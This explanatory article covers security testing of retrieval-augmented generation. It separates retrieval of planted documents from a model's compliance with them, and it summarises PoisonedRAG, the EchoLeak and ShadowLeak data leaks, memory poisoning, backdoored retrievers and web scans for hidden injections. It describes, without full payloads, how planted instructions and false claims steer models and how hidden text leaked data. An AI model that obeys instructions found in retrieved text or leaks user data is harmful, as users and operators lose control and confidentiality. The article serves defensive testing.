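# Telling retrieval failures from instruction-following failures in retrieval-augmented generation

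## What can go wrong when a model reads retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a query using documents that software fetches from an outside collection when the query arrives. Researchers at Facebook (now Meta) introduced it in 2020. Without retrieval, a model can draw only on its training data, and it sometimes gives plausible answers that are wrong. RAG lets an operator supply recent news, company records or medical literature without retraining the model.

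The same arrangement exposes the system to attack, because someone with no direct access to the model may still be able to add a text to the collection. The attack works only if the system retrieves that text for somebody's query and the model does or says what the attacker wanted. Different parts of the system control these two steps, so a tester who records only whether the attack worked learns little about which part to repair.

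### One query, from question to answer

An employee at a hypothetical company asks its assistant how long she has to claim her travel expenses. The assistant answers questions using handbooks, wiki pages and old support tickets.

Before she asks her question, software splits every document into passages, which engineers call chunks. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that a long chunk buries its main point, while a short one can cut a thought in half. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. The system stores these vectors in an index. A tutorial by the AI company Anthropic, *Enhancing RAG with contextual retrieval* (2024), uses nine codebases split into 737 chunks, while research collections can contain millions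 of texts.

When the employee's question arrives, an embedding model turns it into a vector as well, and the retriever compares that vector with the stored ones. The usual yardstick is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The score lies between −1 and 1. For example, with two-number vectors, a query at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while the same query and a passage at (4, −3) score 0. Real vectors contain far more numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. The retriever sorts the passages by score and passes on the k highest-ranked, called the top-k. In many systems, a second model called a reranker then scores these candidates more finely, reorders them and keeps fewer of them. An attacker may also try to manipulate the reranker.

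The remaining passages go into the context, the text that the generator (the language model) reads for one query. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this assembly as a separate stage because it is where software formats the chosen passages into the prompt. The generator reads the operator's directions, the question and the passages, then writes an answer, such as "ninety days".

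A passage ranks high because it resembles the question. The similarity score doesn't measure whether the passage is true or who wrote it. A false or malicious passage can therefore reach the model's context by the same route as a genuine document, and *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) gives this shared route as a reason models often trust retrieved text implicitly.

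### Planted documents and what they contain

A planted document is a text that an attacker has put where the system may retrieve it. In the invented company, it could be a support ticket that an outsider filed months ago. The victim is the employee who asks about expenses. Her question is harmless, so a filter that checks only the question will miss the attack. One ticket can affect everyone whose questions retrieve it.

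A retrieved ticket might contain an instruction addressed to the model, such as to send the reader to an outside website. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker places instructions in material the model will read. The ticket might instead contain no instruction but state a false claim as if it were a handbook rule, such as that staff must file claims within ten days. This is knowledge poisoning, in which an attacker adds false claims to the collection the system retrieves from. A single document can contain both instructions to the model and false claims.

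In security testing, a retrieval failure occurs when a planted document reaches the context. Engineers also use the phrase when the retriever misses a useful document. Anthropic's tutorial reports a "retrieval failure rate" in that sense, and Anthropic's *Contextual Retrieval Appendix II* plots one minus recall, the share of useful material absent from the top results. A retrieval failure in the security sense does not harm the answer by itself. The model may read the planted ticket, ignore it and reply with the correct ninety days.

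Harm requires the model to comply, which it can do in two ways:

- An instruction-following failure occurs when the model carries out an instruction found in a planted document, which neither the user nor the operator gave.
- Accepting a false claim means that the model repeats a planted falsehood as true although the document contained no instruction.

The distinction affects how an operator can fix the problem. An operator can reasonably require that the model never follow instructions in a retrieved ticket, and can train or prompt it accordingly. When the model accepts a false claim, it is much harder to say what it did wrong, because it answered from the documents, as the operator asked. A model that ignored every embedded instruction could still tell the employee that she has ten days.

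Neither distinction closely matches how the literature classifies attacks. Xu and colleagues, who reviewed 135 works, classify each attack by the point in the pipeline where the attacker first acts. Of 64 papers mainly about attacks, they file 42 under poisoning before retrieval and only one under exploitation of retrieved context, yet several of the 42 describe attacks that plant documents containing instructions. A reader therefore can't tell from an attack's category alone what the model did wrong.

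### How one success rate can describe two different systems

Most security papers summarise an attack by its attack success rate, the share of all tested queries for which the attacker's aim is met, whatever the stage that decided it. Two further quantities take it apart. The exposure rate is the share of tested queries for which the planted document reaches the context. The compliance rate is the share of exposed queries for which the model does or says what the attacker planted the document to bring about. Then

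attack success rate = exposure rate × compliance rate

Suppose a tester runs N queries, the planted document reaches the context in E of them, and the attack succeeds in S of those E. The overall success rate, S/N, equals the rate at which the document reaches the context, E/N, times the success rate once it is there, S/E.

This holds as long as success without exposure is negligible. Sometimes it isn't, because a model can give the attacker's preferred answer for reasons of its own. If that happens in a share b of the unexposed queries, and e and c stand for the exposure and compliance rates, the full expression is

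attack success rate = e × c + (1 − e) × b

Running the same queries with no planted document gives a clean baseline, which shows whether the extra term matters. *ToxicRAG* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the answer adopts the attacker's claim after the poisoning and the clean answer did not already do so. In one set of tests in *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), 27 answers endorsed the attacker's claim, but the injected passages caused only 22 of those endorsements.

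Suppose a planted document reaches system A's context for 15% of queries, and A's model complies with it in 80% of those cases. In system B, the document reaches the context for 80% of queries, and the model complies in 15% of those cases. Both systems comply on 12% of all queries, so that single figure hides the difference between them.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rate | 15% | 80% |
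| Compliance rate | 80% | 15% |
| Attack success rate | 12% | 12% |
| Success rate if the attacker perfects retrieval | 80% | 15% |
| Success rate if the attacker perfects the content | 15% | 80% |

Systems A and B both score 12%, but A's retriever usually keeps the malicious document out of the context, while B's model usually ignores the document's instructions. A buyer who compares only the scores would miss this difference. An attacker who learns to get the document into every context raises the success rate to 80% against A but only to 15% against B. Writing more effective content helps the attacker more against B. A's exposure may also rise if its operator installs a new embedding model or opens the collection to a new source, and its model would stop few of the attacks that reached it.

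These projections simplify by changing one rate while holding the other fixed. Queries exposed only after the attacker improves retrieval may differ from those exposed before, and a change that helps the text rank may also make it less persuasive. The projections also rest on unequal evidence, since in a test of 100 queries, A's compliance rate would come from 15 exposed cases and B's from 80.

Published work is inconsistent about reporting retrieval and compliance separately. *GuardRAG* (2026), which proposes a defence that filters passages after retrieval, computes attack success over all evaluated queries, whether or not the system retrieved a poisoned document. *ToxicRAG* reports a retrieval rate alongside the success rate. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) point out that most evaluations of indirect prompt injection assume the malicious text is already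 in the context, for instance by having the user ask about the latest email when that email is the planted one. The success rate from such a test is a compliance rate, and multiplying it by a small exposure rate could give a very low overall success rate.

### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

The two-part view of these knowledge poisoning attacks goes back to *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then plants a text that must meet two conditions for the system to give that answer. The retrieval condition requires the text to be among the top-k results for the question. The generation condition requires the model to give the false answer when the planted text is its only context. These conditions can conflict, because a text that closely mirrors the question ranks very well but may not make the model give the false answer. PoisonedRAG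 therefore builds each planted text from two parts, one for each condition.

The experiments used three public question-answering datasets. Natural Questions and HotpotQA use Wikipedia collections of roughly 2.7 and 5.2 million texts, and MS-MARCO uses a collection of about 8.8 million texts from web pages. For each dataset, the researchers chose 100 questions with short factual answers, had GPT-4 propose a wrong answer to each, and planted five texts per question. The system retrieved five texts at a time, so the planted texts could fill the whole context. In the black-box setting, the harder of two for the attacker, the attacker could neither inspect the retriever nor query it. An attack counted as a success if the wrong answer appeared in the model's reply.

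The black-box attack succeeded for 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO when Google's PaLM 2 was the generator. Across eight models, including GPT-4 and several versions of LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, the success rate ranged from 88% to 99%.

The attacks that Zou and colleagues used for comparison help explain the two failures better than their headline result does. The table gives their results with PaLM 2. "Retrieved" is the average share of the five planted texts that reached the top five.

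| Planted text | Natural Questions: retrieved | Natural Questions: success | HotpotQA: retrieved | HotpotQA: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question itself, with no answer | 100% | 3% | 100% | 6% |
| Random-looking characters tuned to the retriever | 99% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| A string tuned to steer the generator | 0% | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% | 99% | 93% |
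| A false passage without the part meant for retrieval | 48% | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 96% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

Three of the five rival attacks fail either to get their text retrieved or to change the model's answers. The bare question and the random-looking characters fill the context but change almost no answers. The string tuned to steer the generator is never retrieved. All three look equally weak by success rate alone, but a defender would draw opposite conclusions about the retriever from the first two and the third.

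The string that never got in also shows a limit of testing the whole system at once. With no exposed queries there is no compliance rate to compute, so the 2% leaves open what PaLM 2 would have done had it read the text. (It does give a rough idea of how often success occurred without exposure in these experiments, which was about one or two questions in a hundred.)

The instruction and the false passage do not fit the pattern in which a single condition fails. On Natural Questions, patchy retrieval limited both attacks, but on HotpotQA nearly all the planted texts reached the context, and the attacks succeeded for 93% and 100% of questions. How reliably the same kind of text is retrieved can therefore vary greatly between collections. Once the texts were retrieved, PaLM 2 was about as likely to obey an instruction as to accept a false claim.

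The "retrieved" columns show the share of planted texts that were retrieved, which can be lower than the share of questions exposed to one, because retrieving one of five planted texts is enough to expose a question. On Natural Questions, only 48% of the planted texts were retrieved, but the false passage succeeded for 69% of questions. Treating 48% as the exposure rate would give an impossible compliance rate of 144%. Exposure must have been at least close to 69%.

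The success rate depends heavily on how many planted texts reach the model. In a separate experiment, Zou and colleagues controlled how many black-box planted texts were among the five texts that the model read. On Natural Questions, the success rate was 48% with one planted text, 76% with two, 84% with three and 100% with all five. They suspect that the model could still answer some questions from the clean passages. The 97% therefore applies to an attacker who could plant five documents per question and fill nearly all of the context. An attacker limited to one would have done about half as well. A compliance rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many planted and genuine documents were in the context.

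In Zou and colleagues' white-box setting, where the attacker could study the retriever's internals, every planted text for Natural Questions reached the top five results, up from 96%, but the attack's success rate stayed at 97%. On HotpotQA, where every planted text was already being retrieved, the success rate fell from 99% to 94%. They suspect that tuning the text for the retriever slightly damaged its meaning.

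These percentages are dated because they come from models released in 2023 or earlier, although the 2025 version of *PoisonedRAG*, in the proceedings of the USENIX Security Symposium, repeats the headline results. When *Prevented is Not Protected* re-ran the attack on 100 questions per dataset with no defence in place, a single planted passage led the system to endorse the false claim for 42 questions from Natural Questions and 35 from HotpotQA. Five passages raised the counts to 59 and 77. An automated judge marked another 9 to 25 answers in each group as uncertain, so the gap from the original 97% and 99% partly reflects stricter scoring. Newer attacks come closer to the original rates. *InceptionRAG* (2026) reports success rates of 88% on Natural Questions and 90% on HotpotQA with only two planted documents in a context of ten, though it tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is also no longer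 a recent model.

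## Listing the routes by which a planted document can enter

Before testers can measure how often a planted document reaches the context, they have to decide who could plant one and where. They therefore start by listing everyone who can write text that the system may later retrieve. Many of these people have no account on the system, such as customers who file support tickets, strangers who send email, and anyone who publishes a web page that a crawler later copies.

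For each route, the inventory should answer four questions:

- Who can write there, and how many documents could that person add?
- Which users' questions can retrieve the text?
- How long does the text stay available?
- Does the text that software extracts match what a person sees?

More people can plant a document on the public web than in any other source. If the system searches the live web, the planted text lasts as long as its page stays up. If the operator copies pages into a collection, the copy remains until the next crawl, even if the attacker has taken the page down.

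Anyone who knows an employee's address can send her an email, but usually only her own assistant searches her mailbox, so an attacker must email each victim separately. Outsiders can also write support tickets and product reviews, and a single one may appear in answers to all users. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* models such an attacker, who can submit reviews and tickets and question the chatbot without limit, but cannot access the model's weights and can only guess at the operator's instructions.

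Shared drives and wikis normally accept text only from employees, contractors and invited guests, but employees also save files that outsiders wrote. A supplier's brochure on the shared drive may carry the name of the employee who saved it, but the inventory should list the supplier as its writer. An employee who uploads a contract for a summary usually affects only her own conversation, unless the software also indexes the file for her colleagues. An operator needs to know who wrote each file and whose conversations it can affect before choosing write and access controls.

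The value of human review depends on what text the software extracts from a file, because a reviewer sees the finished page while the model receives the extracted characters. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, a laboratory test for the security company Forcepoint, Gibney hid instructions in an email's formatting code, where the recipient would not see them. The summarizer, which had no protections, followed them in every run. Gibney gave it the email directly, so the test measured compliance but not retrieval.

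### What scans of the public web found

In 2026, two companies reported finding instructions for AI systems on public websites. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive whose monthly snapshots each hold 2 to 3 billion pages. It first selected pages containing well-known phrases from prompt injection attacks. It then used its Gemini model to assess the purpose of each suspicious text and whether it fitted the surrounding page, and people reviewed the results. The two later steps were necessary because most of the first matches were harmless, such as research papers and blog posts about prompt injection.

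Much of what remained was fairly harmless too. Some site owners had hidden jokes that would change an assistant's tone, and some had added context for AI summaries. Others promoted their own business or tried to keep AI systems away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. The two types Google labelled malicious were a small number of texts aimed at stealing data and others that would delete files on the user's machine. Google thought its deletion example was unlikely to work and saw few signs that attackers had adopted the more advanced techniques from published research.

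Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the increase doesn't show how common such pages are. The archive leaves out most social media and sites that require a login, and the first filter would miss unfamiliar wording. A search for instructions also can't find pages that only state falsehoods, which are enough for knowledge poisoning.

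Forcepoint searched live sites for similar phrases. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten cases, whose aims included taking payments, stealing keys, deleting files, blocking answers and advertising a website. Only one of the ten texts was visible to visitors. Four were in HTML comments, which are notes in a page's code that browsers don't display. Another four were hidden with styling or accessibility settings, and one was in the page's metadata. Whether hidden text reaches a model depends on the software that extracts the page's content. A program that keeps only ordinary text may drop comments and metadata but let through text hidden by styling, while one that passes on the raw code includes everything.

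Neither company showed that an assistant had retrieved or obeyed any of these texts. Sewani writes that every case ends in a real-world action but documents no assistant taking one. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the two reports and notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint took the reuse of templates across sites as a sign of organised tooling.

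Academic researchers have searched more widely. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) covers part of the October 2025 Common Crawl. It also includes 3,346 snapshots from Censys and Shodan, which catalogue internet-connected servers, because a crawler can miss servers that no other site links to.

### EchoLeak, from an email to a data leak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial product that answers employees' questions using their email, files and chat history. Every step of an attack using the flaw worked against Copilot. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw, and one of them explains how it worked in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025).

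The attack began with an email to an employee. Only people inside the organisation could use Copilot, but because Copilot searched their mailboxes, any outsider could write text for it to read. Microsoft's classifier was meant to catch emails with instructions for the assistant, but it let through the researchers' email, which resembled ordinary business correspondence.

The email then stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question. The researchers had sent a long email covering many workplace topics, because one on a single narrow subject would have matched few questions. Copilot retrieved it for questions on various subjects. The researchers did not know how Copilot's retriever worked, and Ravia reports no exposure rate.

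With the email in its context, the model failed at instruction following. It took sensitive information from the rest of the context, which could include internal files and earlier messages, and put it inside a web address in its answer. The email's instructions also kept Copilot from citing it, so nothing showed the employee where the answer's odd content came from. Ravia gives no compliance rate either.

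Data leaked only when software contacted that address. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, and browser rules blocked images from unapproved sites, but the researchers found gaps in both. The employee's browser automatically tried to load an image, and an approved Microsoft service forwarded the request, with the data in it, to the attacker's server. Closing this gap in the browser rules would have stopped the leak without changing how often Copilot retrieved the email or followed its instructions. "Zero-click" means the employee didn't have to open the email or click anything, although she did have to ask Copilot a question.

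According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft made the first repairs in April and the full fix in May, before the public disclosure on 11 June. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers and said that customers didn't need to do anything, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. The changes reportedly included options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in certain contexts, which would lower the exposure rate but also lose some useful answers.

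There is no evidence that anyone used EchoLeak against a real victim. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also reports no known exploitation. Reddy and Gujral call it a "real-world" exploit, meaning that it worked on a product in everyday use. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, but neither score measures how often an attack would succeed.

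*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when connected to Gmail. The outgoing request came from the research service itself, so the victim's employer might find no trace in its own logs. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed in early August. No evidence emerged of a campaign against the public using this flaw either.

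### Text that an assistant saves to its own memory

Some assistants save notes from one conversation and retrieve them in later ones. An outsider's document may influence what the assistant saves, and the note remains after the document has left the context. An inventory that lists only people will miss this route because the assistant writes the notes.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways planted text can enter an assistant's memory. The text may contain an instruction to save something. The operator may instruct the assistant to save anything useful, leaving the model to decide what qualifies. Software may condense a long conversation into a summary, and an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser) may turn a finished task into a procedure for next time. Only the first requires an explicit instruction in the text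 itself, so a false claim that contains no instruction can also end up in memory. Current systems also lack a robust way to track where an entry came from. In the paper's tests on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, such attacks succeeded about half the time on average.

Memory adds a stage before exposure and compliance, because the assistant must first save the planted text. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured all three stages. The attacker controls a document that the user shares with the assistant, but the attacker cannot see the memory or take part in later conversations. The table gives some of the results for false memories meant to change the assistant's actions, in cases where the user later made a related request.

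| Model | Planted memory written | Retrieved later, once written | Acted on, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

The models differ most in what they save to memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved the planted memory, but it acted on the memory more than half the time once it was in context. A test that started with the poisoned memory already in place would make Claude look much more vulnerable to this attacker than it is, while one that recorded only the final outcome would not show how much Claude's safety depends on what it saves.

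Across all six models and both types of memory that Pulipaka and colleagues tested, the system retrieved planted memories for 90% to 98% of related requests and 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. In these tests, a separate model chose which memories to retrieve. Some assistants instead put every stored memory into every context, so the model is certain to see a planted memory once it is stored. In a small manual check on public web interfaces, attacks planted the intended memory in 24 of 25 tries on both ChatGPT and Claude. The researchers used only attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so this result does not estimate the general success rate.

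Older results often assume a more capable or more patient attacker. *MINJA*, an attack that plants memories through ordinary conversation with an agent, reportedly stored its text in over 95% of attempts. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) objects that the tests used largely idealised conditions, and *MemPoison* (2026) points out that the attacker needs a separate text for each target question. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), another attack, through web pages, needs the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, so deleting duplicates would defeat it. *MemoryDojo* (2026) assumes a weaker attacker, who changes a result that a tool returns to the agent but leaves the user's requests, the operator's instructions and the memory software alone.

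Businesses already try to plant memories in AI assistants for advertising. Microsoft reported in 2026 that it had found 50 distinct attempts by 31 apparently legitimate companies in 60 days of email traffic. Most of the websites involved used buttons that offered an AI summary. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt, which included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The instruction therefore arrived as if the user had typed it, so a scan of retrieved documents would miss it. Microsoft's figure counts attempts, and their effect varied between assistants and over time.

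### A tampered retriever

An attacker can also alter the software that decides what to retrieve. The attacker still needs a planted document, but the altered software can make even a single poorly placed one appear almost every time.

*Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Clop and Teglia, 2024) considers an attack in which a developer trains a retriever on data from the attacker. The data links questions on a chosen topic to a single planted document, which then ranked first for 97% to 100% of questions on that topic. When the retriever was left unaltered and a small set of documents was planted, one of them ranked first for only 6% to 63% of questions. The 63% was for Alzheimer's disease in a collection of 3,633 medical texts, and the 6% was for nutrition, a broader subject, in a collection of over five million.

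Ordinary quality checks would not reveal the tampering, because a developer would still see the improvement expected from training. On the medical collection, the first result was relevant for 51% or 52% of normal questions with the tampered retrievers, compared with 52% after training without tampering and 48% with no extra training.

Few outsiders can persuade a company to train on their data, but many companies download ready-made embedding models. *DisarmRAG* (2025) describes an attacker who publishes a tampered model and promotes it until others adopt it. The usual safety checks on model files scan for harmful code and would not detect harmful behaviour stored in the model's weights. An inventory should therefore list the supplier of the embedding model and of any data used to adjust it, alongside the people who write documents.

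### A filled-in inventory

Suppose the company in the travel-expenses example has a second assistant, which drafts replies for its customer-support staff. The assistant searches old tickets, product reviews, suppliers' web pages and a shared drive, reads files that customers attach, and keeps a memory for each staff member. Its embedding model is a free download. The last column gives the attacker a tester should simulate.

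| Route | Who can write | Whose answers it can reach | How long it stays | Hidden text possible? | Attacker to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tickets | Any customer | All support staff | Three years | Yes, in formatted messages | Customer who knows common questions; 1 and 5 tickets |
| Product reviews | Anyone with a free account | All support staff | Until a moderator deletes them | No, plain text only | Same knowledge; 1 and 10 reviews |
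| Suppliers' web pages | Suppliers, and visitors who can comment | All support staff | Until the weekly crawl replaces the copy | Yes | Visitor who knows which pages the crawler copies; 1 comment |
| Attached files | The customer who opened the ticket | Staff who handle that ticket | Until the ticket closes | Yes | Customer who knows the subject of the ticket; 1 file |
| Shared drive | Staff, contractors, and outsiders whose files staff save | All support staff | No limit | Yes | Supplier who knows the product range; 1 file |
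| Assistant's memory | The assistant, after reading any of the above | The member of staff whose conversation created it | Until someone deletes it | Yes, unless staff check saved memories | Customer with no view of the memory; 1 ticket |
| Embedding model | Its publisher | All support staff | Until the company replaces it | Not applicable | Publisher who controls the model; 1 planted ticket |

Old tickets should come first because any customer can write one, all support staff can retrieve it, and it lasts for years. The larger number in that row is five because the company allows each customer five open tickets. A single ticket is also worth testing because, in experiments by Zou and colleagues, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions roughly halved when the model read one planted text instead of five. An attacker with several accounts could file more than five tickets, so the limit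 works only if the company can recognise such accounts.

Customers cannot question this assistant directly, but they can learn from the replies staff send them whether a planted ticket had any effect. They can also read the public help pages and guess what other customers ask. An attacker who finds out which embedding model the company downloaded can download it too and check on their own computer how closely a text matches likely questions. The ticket test therefore needs a second version in which the attacker knows which model the company uses.

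The last two rows need different procedures. To test the embedding model, the tester compares its rankings with those of a copy from a trusted source, using the same planted ticket. To test the memory route, the assistant reads the ticket in one conversation, and a staff member asks a related question in a new one some days later.

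## Measuring how often a planted document is retrieved

From the completed inventory, a tester can take the first row, the customer who files one support ticket, and measure how often that ticket would reach the model. The tester adds the ticket to the collection, runs the retrieval software on a set of questions, and counts the questions for which the software returns the ticket. The test doesn't need a language model to write answers, and searches take little compute, so the set can include hundreds or thousands of questions.

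### Running the test

The test collection should be a full copy of the real one, or at least as dense in relevant documents. A planted ticket about refunds is ranked against the genuine documents about refunds, so a copy that omits most of those documents can overstate how often the ticket is retrieved.

The questions should come from the system's logs, in the users' own words. Some assistants rewrite a question before searching, so the tester should also record the query the retriever received. Chang and colleagues saw agents change questions substantially. In one of their email tasks, a planted text that just repeated the user's question reached the top five results only 56% of the time.

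The tester then files one planted ticket through the form that customers use, so that the usual software extracts, splits and embeds it. Shortcuts at this step can change the result. In the main tests of *Prevented is Not Protected*, the embedding model processed up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each ordinary passage but up to 512 of each planted one, and the researchers ran controls with equal lengths to test whether the difference mattered. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) notes that splitting text into small, overlapping chunks can repeat a planted claim and give it more chances of being retrieved.

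After re-indexing, the tester runs every question and logs the ticket's rank in the retriever's list, after any reranker, and in the final context, where software may drop passages to save space. The rank is worth recording even when the ticket doesn't reach the final context, because a ticket ranked sixth came much closer to being included than one ranked four-thousandth.

The tester should remove each planted ticket before testing the next, because a leftover ticket may be retrieved too. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted five texts for each of 323 medical queries in a single collection. With one of their retrievers, 80.5% of queries brought up a text written for that query, but 96.6% brought up at least one planted text.

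### The score a planted document has to beat

Recall at k is normally the share of all relevant documents that appear in the top k results. This test counts a single planted document as the only relevant one, so recall at k is 1 for a question if that document appears in the top k and 0 if it doesn't. The average is the share of questions that score 1, and it equals the exposure rate if the generator reads exactly those k results.

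The clean documents set the bar. Let s_k(q) be the similarity between a question q and the k-th best clean document. A single planted document d reaches the top k when

sim(q, d) > s_k(q)

because at most k − 1 clean documents can then score higher. Chang and colleagues call s_k(q) the corpus competition level. A tester can compute it before planting anything, and the questions with the lowest values are the easiest targets.

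Here is an invented log for one planted refund ticket, with k = 5:

| Question about | Planted ticket's score | Fifth clean passage's score | Planted ticket's rank | In the top five? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds after 30 days | 0.81 | 0.74 | 2 | Yes |
| Refunds for a gift | 0.76 | 0.77 | 7 | No |
| The cost of return postage | 0.70 | 0.79 | 23 | No |
| The warranty on used items | 0.72 | 0.66 | 1 | Yes |

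Recall at 5 is 50%, because the planted ticket ranked in the top five for the warranty question but not for the gift question. Its score was higher on the gift question, but the genuine passages there were also a better match. It missed the top five by 0.01, so a slight change to its wording could get it retrieved for that question too. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026) instead measures the planted text's margin over the top clean document. This is stricter, since a planted text can score below the best clean document and still rank fourth.

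### Eleven collections, one planted text per query

Chang and colleagues used this measure on eleven public collections from BEIR, a standard set of retrieval benchmarks. They took 100 queries from each, planted one text per query, and checked whether it reached the top five results. The text contained an instruction to give a fixed answer whatever the question. They planted it either unchanged or with a few extra tokens in front. They chose these tokens to make the text more similar to the query, using an optimisation technique called the Cross-Entropy Method.

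The attacker could not read the collection or look inside the embedding model, but could send texts to the model and receive their vectors. Tuning one text cost about $0.21 with the tested OpenAI or Voyage AI model.

The plain instruction never reached the top five in any collection. The table shows how often the tuned text did with GTE, an open embedding model.

| Collection | 3 added tokens | 5 added tokens | 10 added tokens |
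|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO (web search) | 7.9% | 35.3% | 74.0% |
| ArguAna (arguments) | 1.8% | 16.6% | 77.5% |
| TREC-COVID (medical research) | 0.4% | 7.6% | 87.6% |
| FiQA (finance) | 31.6% | 73.4% | 97.8% |
| Natural Questions | 7.0% | 48.8% | 98.6% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 10.2% | 62.4% | 99.8% |
| HotpotQA | 11.4% | 80.4% | 100% |
| SCIDOCS (scientific citations) | 24.0% | 78.2% | 100% |
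| DBPedia (named entities) | 45.8% | 91.4% | 100% |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 77.8% | 98.6% | 100% |
| NFCorpus (medicine) | 94.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 28.4% | 63.0% | 94.1% |

Retrieval was close to 100% on eight of the eleven benchmarks and ranged from 74% to 88% on the other three, although the paper's abstract describes it as near-100% across all eleven. On FiQA, the researchers also tested eight embedding models, from small open ones to commercial services. The tuned text reached the top five for 90% of queries with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and for 100% with the other seven, so choosing a larger or newer model gave little protection.

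These rates are for an attacker who knew the exact wording of each query and tuned a separate text for it. Chang and colleagues tested only retrieval by embeddings, not systems that combine embeddings with keyword search or that rerank the results.

### Why a false passage gets in without tuning

The retrieval rate of zero for plain instructions applies to text unrelated to the question. In *Architecture Matters*, however, Korn (2026) planted ordinary false passages without tuning them, and about 61.5% reached the top ten. Chang and colleagues found similar results in a smaller test of knowledge poisoning. Their untuned false passages reached the top five for 56% of queries from Natural Questions, 46% from MS MARCO and 100% from HotpotQA.

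The false passages were retrieved because they were on the topic of the query. A passage that names the wrong author of a novel still mentions the novel and its writing, so its vector is close to that of a question about who wrote the novel. A general instruction to answer "Yes" mentions neither. In one of Chang and colleagues' tests, the similarity between a query and an unrelated instruction was as low as about −0.1. Even in NFCorpus, where competition was weak, the fifth clean document's similarity to the query averaged about 0.64.

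Instructions can be on topic too. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, instructions that asked for a false answer to a particular question usually reached the top five. Repeating the question in the planted text also works well. In Chang and colleagues' knowledge poisoning test, false passages with the question added reached the top five for 97% to 100% of queries, although they write that this method yields "only modest gains". It did badly, at around 20%, in their main experiment on ArguAna, where the queries average 193 words and they allowed only a short piece of added text.

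Sung and colleagues separated the effect of the topic from that of the instruction. For each query, they planted five texts that repeated the query, either alone or followed by a standard attack instruction. With a small modern embedding model, at least one of the five texts reached the top ten for every query when they contained no instruction. With the instruction added, this happened for 100% of queries on SciFact and 98.8% on NFCorpus.

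An attacker doesn't need the whole question. For each of 162 SciFact queries with at least eight distinctive words, Sung and colleagues planted texts containing a random subset of those words. Two words put a planted text in the top ten for 39.5% of the queries, and four words did so for 89.5%. The retriever combined keyword matching with an older statistical model of meaning. A tester who plants only a bare instruction will therefore get a rate near zero, which is little evidence of how often an attacker who can guess what people ask would succeed. The simplest attack worth testing is an untuned text on the right topic.

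### Competing documents and the size of the collection

In Chang and colleagues' results, the planted text was retrieved less often when the clean documents scored higher. On MS MARCO, the fifth-ranked clean document had an average similarity of 0.75 for queries where the planted text was retrieved and 0.82 for those where it wasn't. On NFCorpus, where the average was about 0.64, the planted text was always retrieved. Other differences between queries could have contributed, but the ranking rule explains the direction, because a higher-scoring fifth document can only make it harder for a planted text with the same score to reach the top five.

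They found no relationship between how often planted documents were retrieved and the size of the collection. MS MARCO, with 8.8 million documents, had the lowest rate, but FEVER, with 5.4 million, was almost as vulnerable as NFCorpus, which has 3,633 by Sung and colleagues' count.

*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with this. It used a different attack and planted one document per query. The planted document reached the top ten for 84.6% of queries in a collection of 361,000 passages, but for 74.2% in a sampled test built to the scale of 21 million passages.

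Both results can be right. Exposure should fall as a single collection grows, because adding clean documents can never lower s_k(q) and some of them will probably be good matches. Chang and colleagues compared eleven different collections, and exposure depended more on how well each one covered its own queries than on its size.

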